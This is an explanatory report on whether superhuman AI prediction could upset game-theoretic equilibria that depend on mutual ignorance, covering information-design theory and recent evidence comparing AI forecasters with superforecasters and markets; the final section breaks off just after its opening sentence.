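# Can superhuman prediction destabilize equilibria that depend on mutual uncertainty?

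## What does it mean for an arrangement to depend on ignorance?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Many of the stable arrangements it describes are between people who do not know everything about one another. Nuclear powers do not know exactly where each other's missile submarines are. Contractors bidding for a job do not know what their rivals will charge. Neither an insurer nor its customers know which customers will fall ill. Sometimes everyone would do better without this ignorance. In other cases the arrangement depends on it, and a party that learned the missing fact would have reason to behave differently. AI systems that predict better than people do would supply some of these facts, so this section introduces a few terms and a test for telling the two cases apart.

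### The vocabulary of games

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a *game* as any situation in which at least one party can do well only by anticipating how others will respond. Kicking a person down a hill is a game, but kicking a rock down it is not, because a rock can't plan a response. The parties are the *players*, and a player's *payoff* is a number that ranks the outcomes for that player. For example, a commuter might score getting home by six as 1 and getting home later as 0. A *strategy* is a complete plan for whatever may come up, such as "take the bus unless it is full, and then walk". An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Driving on the right is an equilibrium, since a driver who switched sides alone would crash.

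An equilibrium can meet that definition without being good for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells David Hume's story of two farmers who need each other's help to bring in a full harvest and whose corn ripens at different times. The farmer with the later crop expects no help once her neighbour's corn is in, so she gives none, and both let part of their corn rot.

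Some games have no equilibrium in which the players simply pick an action. In matching pennies, two people show heads or tails at the same moment, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose, so the remedy is a *mixed strategy*, a random choice with fixed probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) notes a dispute about what these probabilities are. On one reading, the player actually tosses a coin. On another, the player chooses without randomizing, and the probabilities only describe the opponent's uncertainty about that choice. A better predictor can remove the opponent's uncertainty on the second reading but not on the first, because it cannot forecast a fair coin.

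A richer example, from the encyclopedia's game theory entry, has a fugitive crossing a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits, unseen, at one of them. The first bridge is safe. On the second, falling rocks kill a traveller one time in ten, and on the third, cobras do so one time in five. The safe bridge looks best, which is a reason for the pursuer to wait there, which is a reason to avoid it, and so on in circles. The way out is for the pursuer to randomize so that all three bridges offer the fugitive the same chance of escape. If she waits at them with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, this requires

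1 − *a* = 0.9(1 − *b*) = 0.8(1 − *c*), with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

In the solution, the pursuer waits at the safe bridge about 40 percent of the time, at the rocks 34 percent and at the cobras 26 percent. The fugitive chooses the same bridges about 30, 33 and 37 percent of the time, and escapes about 60 percent of the time. Both can know all these percentages without either gaining anything, but either would gain from knowing which bridge the other has picked this time.

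So far the missing knowledge has been about what someone does, but it can also be about what someone is like. *Private information* is a fact relevant to the game that one player knows and another does not. For example, the seller of a used car might know that the gearbox slips, while the buyer doesn't. A player's *type* is that player's private information, so "a seller with a bad gearbox" is one type of seller.

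The economist John Harsanyi used types to avoid an infinite regress of beliefs. When two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs, the first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced the regress with an imaginary lottery before play begins. The lottery assigns each firm a type, which includes its costs, its finances and its information about the other firm. Each firm sees only its own draw, and both know the odds. Because a type includes what a firm knows about its rival, a firm that secretly acquires a good estimate of its competitor's costs becomes a different type, and the competitor may not realise this.

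A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If every student in a class has privately heard that the teacher will be late, but each believes that nobody else has, the fact is not yet common knowledge. It becomes common knowledge once a student says it aloud to the class. An *information structure* describes who knows what, and who knows that they know it, when people make their choices. If poker players agree to deal all the cards face up, they change the information structure but not the deck or the stakes.

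### Changing only what people know

The poker example already contains most of the test, which Bergemann and Morris (2019) formalize in *Information Design* by splitting a game in two. The "basic game" *G* contains the players, their possible actions, their payoffs and the probabilities they all initially assign to the possible states of the world. The information structure *S* contains each player's possible types and, for every state of the world, the probability of each combination of types. Their framework can describe a real person who decides what others get to know, but they put more emphasis on its use by analysts, who can hold *G* fixed, vary *S* and see how play changes.

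We can compare the equilibria of two games that have the same players, actions and payoffs but different information structures, *S* and *S′*, where somebody knows more under *S′*. An arrangement depends on ignorance if some equilibrium under *S* produces it and no equilibrium under *S′* does.

At the river, the fugitive's 60 percent chance of escape depends on the pursuer's ignorance. If she can see which bridge he is heading for, she waits there and his chance falls to zero, even though the bridges, the gun and everyone's wishes are the same. If instead he can see which bridge she is guarding, her best option is to guard the safe one, and he crosses under the rocks and survives nine times in ten.

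Strictly, the river example stretches Bergemann and Morris's definition, which concerns facts about the world and the players, not observations of another player's move. A pursuer who can see where the other player goes can plan to "wait wherever he goes", which a blind pursuer cannot, so she has more strategies even though her available actions are the same. The extension is harmless as long as the actions and payoffs don't change. Clock time makes no difference by itself. If two firms choose their advertising campaigns months apart, each without knowing what the other has chosen, they are in effect moving simultaneously.

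Many games have several equilibria, and the number can change when the information does. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015) point out in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that there is then no single equilibrium before the change to compare with a single one after it. The test therefore requires that *no* equilibrium under the better-informed structure preserve the arrangement. If only some of them do, better information has made the arrangement less assured, which is a weaker finding but sometimes the only one available.

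It is also hard to say in advance how much a new predictor will reveal. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) partly addresses this problem by characterizing all the outcomes that can arise when players see a given set of signals and possibly others. An analyst can then study what might happen without guessing the exact extra signal.

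Many arrangements involve ignorance but don't depend on it. For example, drivers don't know where the other cars on the road are going, but they would all still keep to the right if they did.

In other cases, ignorance causes the harm. The standard example is George Akerlof's used-car market, which the economist David Friedman summarizes in *How Knowing More Can Make Us Worse Off*. Suppose half the cars are good, worth $8,000 to their owners and $10,000 to buyers, and half are bad, worth $3,000 to their owners and $4,000 to buyers. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value to buyers, $7,000. Owners of good cars refuse that price, buyers realise that only bad cars are left, and the price drops to $4,000 or less. If buyers could tell the cars apart, the good ones would sell too.

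The test should be applied only after naming the arrangement of interest. In this market, that arrangement is trade in good cars, which ignorance prevents. Without this step, the market could be counted as dependent on ignorance, because the outcome in which only bad cars are sold disappears when buyers know more, even though that outcome is a market failure. It is less obvious whether ignorance supports or prevents peace between armed rivals, or affordable insurance for people who might fall ill, and the answer depends on the particular game.

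### What becomes known

The missing knowledge may be about a chance event, such as hail next week; a hidden fact about a player, such as the number of firearms an enemy owns (Harsanyi's example); or a future choice, such as which bridge a fugitive will take. A chance event does not change because someone has predicted it. A player with a secret can hide or disguise it, but often can't change it quickly. People who learn that someone has predicted their choice can choose something else.

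Forecasting and inference are different skills. *Forecasting* is estimating the probability of a future event. *Inference* is working out a hidden present fact, such as a location, a valuation or an intention, from indirect evidence. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made a closely related distinction between "foreknowledge" and "discovery" in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). His example of foreknowledge is predicting tomorrow's weather. Everyone will eventually see the weather, so the forecaster's only advantage is knowing it earlier. Discovery concerns something hidden that may already exist, such as the properties of a material or the millionth digit of pi, and waiting does not reveal it. An inferred secret can therefore stay valuable for years, whereas a forecast loses its value once the event happens.

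The same unknown can require forecasting at first and inference later. A rival who wants to know a contractor's bid must forecast it before the contractor has decided on a figure, but must infer it once the figure is in the envelope. Similarly, nobody can forecast a fair coin toss, but if a careless player tosses the coin in advance and writes down the result, someone else could discover it. One skill often helps with the other, as when a doctor infers a heart defect from a test and then forecasts a heart attack.

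Hirshleifer also distinguished sure information from "merely better" information, which makes probability estimates more accurate but leaves some uncertainty. Most real predictions are merely better, and an arrangement that would collapse under certainty might survive a modest improvement in accuracy.

### Who learns it, and when

One side may learn the fact secretly, one side may learn it openly, or both may learn it. In *one-sided prediction*, one party can predict and the other cannot, and it makes a large difference whether the other party knows this. Bertschinger and colleagues use a standard example of two competing manufacturers, and adding numbers to it shows how large the difference can be. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus the two firms' combined output. If neither firm sees the other's choice before making its own, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the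 second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, and the first firm knows this, the first makes 6 units, the second's best reply is 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The second firm has more information than before but loses nearly half its profit. If the second firm looked in secret, the first would still make 4 units, the second's best reply would still be 4, and each would still earn 16.

When both sides learn something, it matters whether they learn it together. The encyclopedia's entry on common knowledge describes a picnic at which two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then realizes that her own face must be messy, because the other would have wiped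 at the first ring if she had seen a clean face. Both wipe at the second ring. Both already knew that somebody was messy, but the announcement changed what they did by making that fact common knowledge.

Timing matters because people bind themselves when they sign, submit or launch something. Game theorists distinguish the stage before anyone has decided, the stage when players have decided but don't know the others' choices, and the stage when everything is known. The middle stage is the delicate one because a player who learns something in time may still back out if the decision isn't yet irrevocable. The important moment is therefore when a player commits, which can be well after the player decides.

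Friedman gives an example in which the effect of a new genetic test for bad hearts depends on who learns the result and when. The law could ban the test, let insurers demand it and price accordingly, keep the results confidential to the customer, or let insurers know only whether an applicant has taken it. Under the last law, the order of events matters. Someone can buy insurance first, at the price for a random customer, and take the test afterwards. Someone who takes the test first and shows the insurer a bad result can no longer insure against having a bad heart.

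The table sets out four arrangements in these terms.

| Arrangement | What becomes known | Who might learn it | When, relative to commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden missiles | A hidden fact about a player: where the launchers are now (inference) | One state secretly, one state openly, or both states | Before or after a state decides to strike, and before or after the launchers move again |
| A negotiation | A hidden fact about a player: the worst terms a side would accept (inference) | One negotiator secretly or openly, or both | Before the first offer, between offers, or after signing |
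| An insurance pool | A chance event: who will fall ill (forecasting, often with help from inference about present health) | The insurer, the customer, or both | Before or after the customer buys cover |
| A sealed bid | A hidden fact about a player, the rival's valuation (inference), and a future choice, the rival's bid (forecasting until the rival writes it down) | One bidder secretly, one bidder openly, or all bidders | Before or after the learner's own bid becomes final |

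## When does more information leave players worse off?

A person who decides alone cannot lose by receiving free information. Bergemann and Morris use the example of a firm deciding whether to invest in a market that is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose investing earns 0.55 in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one, while staying out earns nothing. A firm that knows only the odds stays out. If it learned the state of the market first, it would invest only when the market was good and earn 0.275 on average. If it instead had a forecast that was right 60 percent of the time, investing after a favourable forecast would earn 0.6 × 0.55 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.07 on average, so the firm would ignore the forecast and still earn zero.

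The statistician David Blackwell turned this observation into a theorem in the early 1950s. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) restates it. One forecast is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it from the other just by adding random noise. Blackwell proved that forecast A is at least as useful as forecast B in every problem a lone decision maker could face if and only if B is a garbling of A. Many pairs of forecasts can't be ranked this way. For example, a forecast of morning rain is more useful than a forecast of afternoon rain to some people and less useful to others.

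The argument assumes that the world stays the same whatever the decision maker knows. A forecast doesn't change the chance of rain, but other people may change their behaviour once they learn that someone is informed. This is why the second manufacturer lost profit when it openly saw the first one's output. It would have liked to promise to ignore what it saw, but Bertschinger and colleagues point out that it could not do so credibly.

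### A card game

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give a small example of the same problem, which they credit to *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003). Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 names a colour aloud, and then player 2 names one. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, whether or not it matches the card. If they name different colours, the player whose colour matches the card gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

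When nobody has seen the card, player 2 should name the colour player 1 did not. Copying yields 2 for certain, while differing yields 6 half the time, or 3 on average. Player 1's expected payoff is also 3.

Now suppose player 1 looks at the card first and player 2 knows he has. If player 1 names the true colour, player 2 copies him and each gets 2. Player 1 can't escape this by lying, because if player 2 expected a lie, he would name the other colour and take the whole 6. Player 2 copies in every equilibrium of this version, so the arrangement that gave each player an expected 3 worked only because player 1 didn't know the colour. Seeing the card cuts his expected winnings by a third, from 3 to 2.

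The result changes with who sees the card and who knows about it.

| Who has seen the card | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Player 1, and player 2 knows it | 2 | 2 |
| Player 1, and player 2 has no idea | 6 | 0 |
| Player 2 only | 1 | 4 |
| Both, and both know it | 2 | 2 |

Player 2 gains from seeing the card even if player 1 knows she has seen it, because he has no information to act on and nobody moves after her.

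The effect also depends on how accurate the information is. Suppose player 1 has only a tip, which is right with probability *q*, and player 2 knows this. If he names the colour in the tip, she gets 2 by copying him and expects 6(1 − *q*) by naming the other colour, so she copies only when *q* is above two thirds. Below that, she still names the other colour and he expects 6*q*. A tip that is right 60 percent of the time raises his expected winnings to 3.60, and one that is right just under two thirds of the time raises them to nearly 4. If the tip is right more than two thirds of the time, they drop to 2.

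More information can leave players worse off even when no one moves second. *Zero-Sum Games Involving Teams Against Teams* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2022) describes a game in which two teams simultaneously guess a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each team's loss grows with its own error, and a team also receives a penalty of 2 if the other team is exactly right. When nobody has any information about the number, both teams guess one half and lose 1/6 on average. When everybody knows the number, both teams name it, since a team can't reduce its own penalty by guessing wrong, and each loses 2. The Hirshleifer effect, the loss of insurance when people learn an outcome too early, also doesn't require anyone to move second.

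### Opponents who can walk away

In the card game, player 2 exploits what player 1 knows by copying him. A player can also respond to a well-informed opponent by refusing to play. Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, analyse a version of matching pennies in which the hider can take a safe option that gives both players 0. Otherwise, the guesser wins 4 and the hider loses 1 if their choices match, and the guesser gets nothing and the hider wins 2 if they don't.

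If neither can see the other's choice, both randomize evenly, and the expected payoffs are 2 for the guesser and 0.5 for the hider. If the guesser always sees the hider's choice first, the hider would lose 1 by playing, so it takes the safe option and both get 0. The guesser would prefer not to see the choice, or to commit to ignoring it, but cannot make that commitment.

Young and Belmonte then let the guesser pay a broker for a chance of seeing the hider's choice. The broker truthfully reveals it with probability *I* and otherwise says nothing. The hider now expects 0.5 − 1.5*I* from playing, which is positive when *I* is below one third. In that range the hider keeps playing and the guesser expects 2 + 2*I* minus the broker's fee, so a small chance of seeing the choice helps the guesser.

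As the price of sight falls, the guesser buys up to a one-third chance of looking and no more, and the hider starts to take the safe option some of the time. The less often the hider plays, the less a further chance of looking is worth, which keeps the market for sight in balance. The hider's use of the safe option also reduces the guesser's winnings. For one price schedule that Young and Belmonte plot, their formulas show the guesser's payoff after the fee peaking at about 2.33. If the price then falls by another seventh, the payoff returns to 2, the same as with no broker, and it approaches 0 as sight becomes nearly free.

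They also prove that any equilibrium in which neither player randomizes survives the broker's arrival, since nobody gains by paying to see a move they already expect. This result doesn't extend to the two manufacturers, who did not randomize either, because the second manufacturer was certain to see the first one's output, and the first knew this and could take advantage of it. In the broker's game, the guesser buys information privately and can choose to buy none.

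A player can also know more about the facts but less about what the opponent will do. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) studies global games, in which players have imperfect and differing information about the underlying economic conditions. It shows that the better-informed player can earn less than the poorly informed one in the only equilibrium. The better-informed player may know the conditions perfectly and still be less certain about the rival's actions.

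### When information cannot hurt its holder

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss. More information cannot hurt its holder in such a game, even when the opponent knows about it. This is because in zero-sum games, unlike games in general, a player's equilibrium payoff equals the most that player can guarantee against any opposing strategy, and extra information can raise that guarantee but can't lower it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel warn that the holder's freedom to ignore the information does not prove the result, because the opponent may change strategy anyway. The river crossing was zero-sum, which is why seeing the other's choice helped whichever player could do it.

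Few of the arrangements in this report are zero-sum. Two nuclear powers would both lose from a war, and a buyer and a seller both lose if they fail to agree. The card game isn't zero-sum either, because the players share $6 when they differ and $4 when they match.

Keeping information secret protects the player who has it in a wider range of games. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, shows that a player whose information alone improves cannot be worse off in equilibrium. He objects that the usual demonstrations that information hurts compare the equilibria of two separate games, which differ in what the opponents know as well as in what the player knows. Neyman instead places both situations inside one larger game. If the opponents can't tell whether the player is informed, they behave the same way in both cases, and Blackwell's reasoning applies again.

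The card game shows a limit to this protection. Suppose player 2 thinks there is a one-in-five chance that player 1 has peeked, and that he names a colour at random if he hasn't. His colour is then right 60 percent of the time. Differing pays her 2.40 on average, so she differs. Player 1 gets 6 if he has peeked and expects 3 if he hasn't. Once she puts the chance of peeking above one in three, she copies him, and he gets 2 either way. Neyman's result still holds, since peeking never leaves player 1 worse off than not peeking. But her suspicion lowers his expected payoff from 3 to 2 even if he never looked. If everyone believes a rival might own a predictor, that belief can therefore upset an arrangement before anyone has used the predictor.

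Bassan and colleagues look for games in which information benefits everyone. Their condition is that, under the better information, one combination of payoffs is the best achievable for every player. A game in which two friends try to meet at whichever of two stations is open satisfies it, because both do best when they meet. When the condition holds, that combination is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium under poorer information gives anyone more. The condition is also necessary in a limited sense. For any range of possible payoffs in which the players disagree about what is best, Bassan and colleagues can construct a game where some player prefers an equilibrium with less information. Less information does not help in every game where interests conflict, so a conflict is a reason to check whether more information does harm, but not enough reason to expect it.

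Whether more information hurts can also depend on the number of possible facts. Whitmeyer (2020), in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, considers someone who can investigate before hearing from a better-informed party, such as an employer who tests applicants before they choose how much education to get. Testing informs the employer directly, but it may also change what applicants later reveal through their education. Suppose the employer cares about education only for what it reveals, and the players always settle on the equilibrium that is best for the employer. Then testing never hurts the employer if there are just two types of applicant, but it can if there are three or more types and three or more possible decisions.

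### What a predictor rules out

Each of these results covers one game and one piece of information, but a real predictor's output is hard to specify in advance. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir took a step towards the general problem in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990). They studied a "maven", an outsider with information the players want, and asked which outcomes the maven could bring about just by choosing what to tell them.

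Bergemann and Morris also imagine an outside adviser who knows the true state of the world and everything the players know. The adviser announces a rule for making recommendations, then privately recommends an action to each player. The rule is *obedient* if every player wants to follow the recommendation, given their own information and whatever the recommendation reveals. They call an obedient rule a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. The adviser need not exist, because any evidence that leads a player to an action has the same effect as a message naming that action. The obedient rules therefore cover everything that could happen if the players had at least their current information.

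Suppose the adviser always tells the investing firm to invest when the market is good, and does so with probability *p* when the market is bad. The firm will follow the advice if its expected gain, ½ × 0.55, is at least its expected loss, ½ × *p*. The adviser can therefore set *p* as high as 0.55. At that value the firm invests 77.5 percent of the time, although it would never invest without advice.

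If the firm has its own signal about the market, it must be willing to follow the advice whether that signal is favourable or unfavourable, which adds conditions the advice must meet. The table shows the limits for signals of different accuracy.

| Accuracy of the firm's own signal | Most often it can invest in a bad market | Least often it can invest in a good market |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 55% | 0% |
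| 60% | 55% | 0% |
| 70% | 46.5% | 15.5% |
| 80% | 31% | 43.6% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 71.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A signal that is right 60 percent of the time rules out no outcomes, because by itself it is too weak to change what the firm would do. More accurate signals narrow the range of possible outcomes until only one is left. Bergemann and Morris (2016) prove more generally that, with any number of players, more information shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria. Their definition of "more information" covers what players learn about one another's information as well as about the world, and under it some pairs of information structures cannot be ranked.

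More information can reduce the number of possible outcomes, even though it also lets a firm invest only when the market is good. Bergemann and Morris explain that information has two effects. It lets players match their actions to the facts, which makes new outcomes possible, and it gives them more reasons to refuse an action, which rules outcomes out. Their set of possible outcomes already includes everything that extra information could make possible, so only the second effect can change it.

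This gives a stronger test of which arrangements depend on ignorance than comparing two information structures does. A predictor removes the outcomes that require someone to act against what they now know. If an arrangement is ruled out at some level of knowledge, giving more information to any of the players will not restore it. Restoring it would require changing the payoffs, the available actions or the initial odds, or making people less informed.

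If the arrangement stays inside the set, it could survive if the players receive the right additional signals, but they may not receive them. The set also does not show which of the remaining outcomes will occur or who will gain, which can depend on details such as whether the players share their signals or receive them privately. The theorem does not cover seeing another player's move in advance, so it could not have predicted that the hider would take the safe option.

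## How well can AI predict events, people and opponents?

In the card game, a tip hurt the player who held it only if it was right more than two thirds of the time. A real predictor's accuracy has to be measured, and people disagree about which questions to test AI forecasters on and whom to compare them with.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the day before the US Senate elections of November 2026, prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, implied a 43 percent chance that Josh Turek would win in Iowa. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people with a long record of unusual accuracy, gave him 52 percent. Turek won, so the company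 scored (1 − 0.52)² = 0.2304 and the market scored (1 − 0.43)² = 0.3249. If he had lost, the company would have scored 0.2704 and the market 0.1849, and the market would have looked more accurate.

One race is therefore weak evidence. Over 16 races, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat wins the uncalled race in Alaska. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, but a score well below that may only mean the questions were easy, so *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) also compares AI models with a forecast that ignores what each question is about.

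A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it calls 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster can be calibrated without being certain. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. Someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A second forecaster who says "80 percent" on a third of mornings and "5 percent" on the rest, and is right about both figures, is equally well calibrated but scores 0.085, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Statisticians call this *resolution*. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a standard formula from 1973 that splits the Brier score into the uncertainty of the events, the forecaster's calibration errors and its resolution.

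Resolution matters most for the arrangements in this report. A navy that gives a submarine a 5 percent chance of being in each of 20 patrol areas may be perfectly calibrated and still not know which one to target.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a test that keeps generating new questions about the future, so a model can't have read the answers during training. Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which a program writes from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and conflict records. The other half are "market questions", taken from forecasting and betting sites.

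*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported on an earlier round, in which superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, November 2025), from a team at the hedge fund Bridgewater, described a system that matched superforecasters. Several AI agents searched the news and made separate forecasts, and a supervising agent then looked up the points on which they disagreed. The last step was a statistical correction for underconfidence, since language models tend to give a probability of 60 percent when the evidence supports 85.

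By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had likely caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41 percent of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests did not detect a difference, but they do not show that there is none.

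AI systems matched superforecasters in May on dataset questions, the half of the test where looking things up helps most. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in preliminary results. Cassi's system had also narrowly beaten the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which more often concern one-off events. No named system had done that before.

However, the human scores all date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions, while the AI systems have answered later questions. To compare them, the institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty, but it warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

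### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same questions to people and machines in the same season. In its FutureEval series, a team of ten professional forecasters plays a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question. With a p-value of 0.935, the result was nearly a tie.

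The score compares how much probability each team gave to the outcome that occurred. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave that outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
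| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the middle of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and the gain in the summer is too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Averaging more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. For now the best forecasts come from a fairly small number of specialized systems, though Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind them.

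### Are the machines adding anything?

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, disputes the ForecastBench comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. It also objects to the questions. For example, whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup counts as a market question, although a sports database provides much of the answer. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch asks for a contest in which superforecasters and leading models answer the same questions under the same rules.

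These are fair criticisms of the 2024 baseline, and the institute had acknowledged the main one. They are weaker against FutureEval. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus as reporting that its professionals beat the bots "by a large margin", but that margin had disappeared in the 2026 results. Hatch's remaining objection is that Metaculus professionals are not Good Judgment superforecasters. That is true, but the difference between two groups of elite forecasters is unlikely to be large enough to change the conclusion.

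The objection that AI forecasters may be copying market prices is harder to dismiss. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before each forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score an entrant would get by submitting that price as its forecast. Of the 527 entrants with enough resolved market questions, 442 did reliably worse than this. None did reliably better after Dominus corrected for the chance that a few of so many entrants would do well by luck.

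The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, did not pass this test, though they and Cassi's system came closest. Both beat the price when tested on their own, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. Testing them this way is defensible because other people had singled them out beforehand. Dominus notes that this is compatible with the institute's claim, which was about whether AI matches superforecasters, not whether either beats the market. Before Dominus wrote, the institute had already published the advantage of seeing the price, and it keeps a separate leaderboard without that advantage.

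AI systems also failed to beat market prices in other tests. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026) tested four leading models on all 104 matches. None beat the market's Brier score, and all four picked the same favourite 92 percent of the time. Alur and colleagues found that Bridgewater's system was slightly less accurate than prices on 1,610 questions from busy markets, but that averaging its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. The system's forecasts must therefore have contained information that the prices didn't. Some firms report large trading profits from systems of this kind.

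Market prices are public, so an arrangement that depends on ignorance has already survived whatever they reveal. A forecast could upset it only by adding information beyond the price, and current evidence suggests that AI forecasts add little. Hidden missiles and sealed bids have no market price, so a predictor may have more to discover but also less information to work from. Results from ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools that outside entrants can use, hint at how much harder prediction is without a price. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, these models scored 68.1 on market questions when they saw the price and 51.5 when they did not.

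### How much is left to predict?

AI may have caught up with the best human forecasters because nobody can do much better. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that forecasting has a high "irreducible error", the error that remains because events are partly random. They think trained people are already close to this limit for geopolitical events such as elections, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software.

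The blogger Scott Alexander quotes that prediction in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but says he has found no decisive refutation of the prediction. He proposes judging it by whether AI forecasters keep improving. If they level off near the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor were probably right about forecasting and perhaps about other skills, but if the improvement continues, the two were wrong. In July 2026, he expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

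The results since then don't settle whether AI is about to overtake people or has hit a ceiling. In either case it would spend some time level with them, so FutureEval's last two seasons would look much the same. Even if AI has hit a ceiling, its forecasts are still much cheaper than people's. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes, where a team of superforecasters would have needed weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. At that price, a small company or a minor power can have forecasts that only a few institutions used to buy.

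The argument from chance also applies only to forecasting. Inferring a hidden present fact, such as a submarine's position, is limited by the available evidence and by how hard the other side works to conceal or corrupt it.

*Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) focuses on that limit. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that adversaries often withhold or falsify the data an analyst most needs. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went 38 days without flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba. Without photographs, CIA analysts reasoned from past Soviet behaviour and concluded that there were no offensive missiles on the island. Brenner thinks a system trained on historical data tends to make the same mistake. He adds that political predictions will stay less accurate than weather forecasts because governments adjust to one another's moves.

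This is a good argument against expecting infallible forecasts, but a weaker one against expecting AI to give any advantage. The human analysts who got Cuba wrong lacked photographs, so an AI system that could draw on more sensors might do better even if its judgment were no better than theirs. The feedback argument also depends on the other government noticing something. A state that keeps its forecast secret and does nothing visible gives its rival no reason to adjust, as with the manufacturer who looked in secret.

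A state or a bidder mostly wants to know what a rival will do *if* it makes a particular move. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. This weakness is less discussed than others but may matter more for strategy. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. To measure conditional forecasting better, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. AI forecasters, like human ones, have also been poor at predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of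 the year.

### Inferring facts about individuals

Inference about people has a shorter record of public testing, and most of the tests involve people who were not trying to conceal anything.

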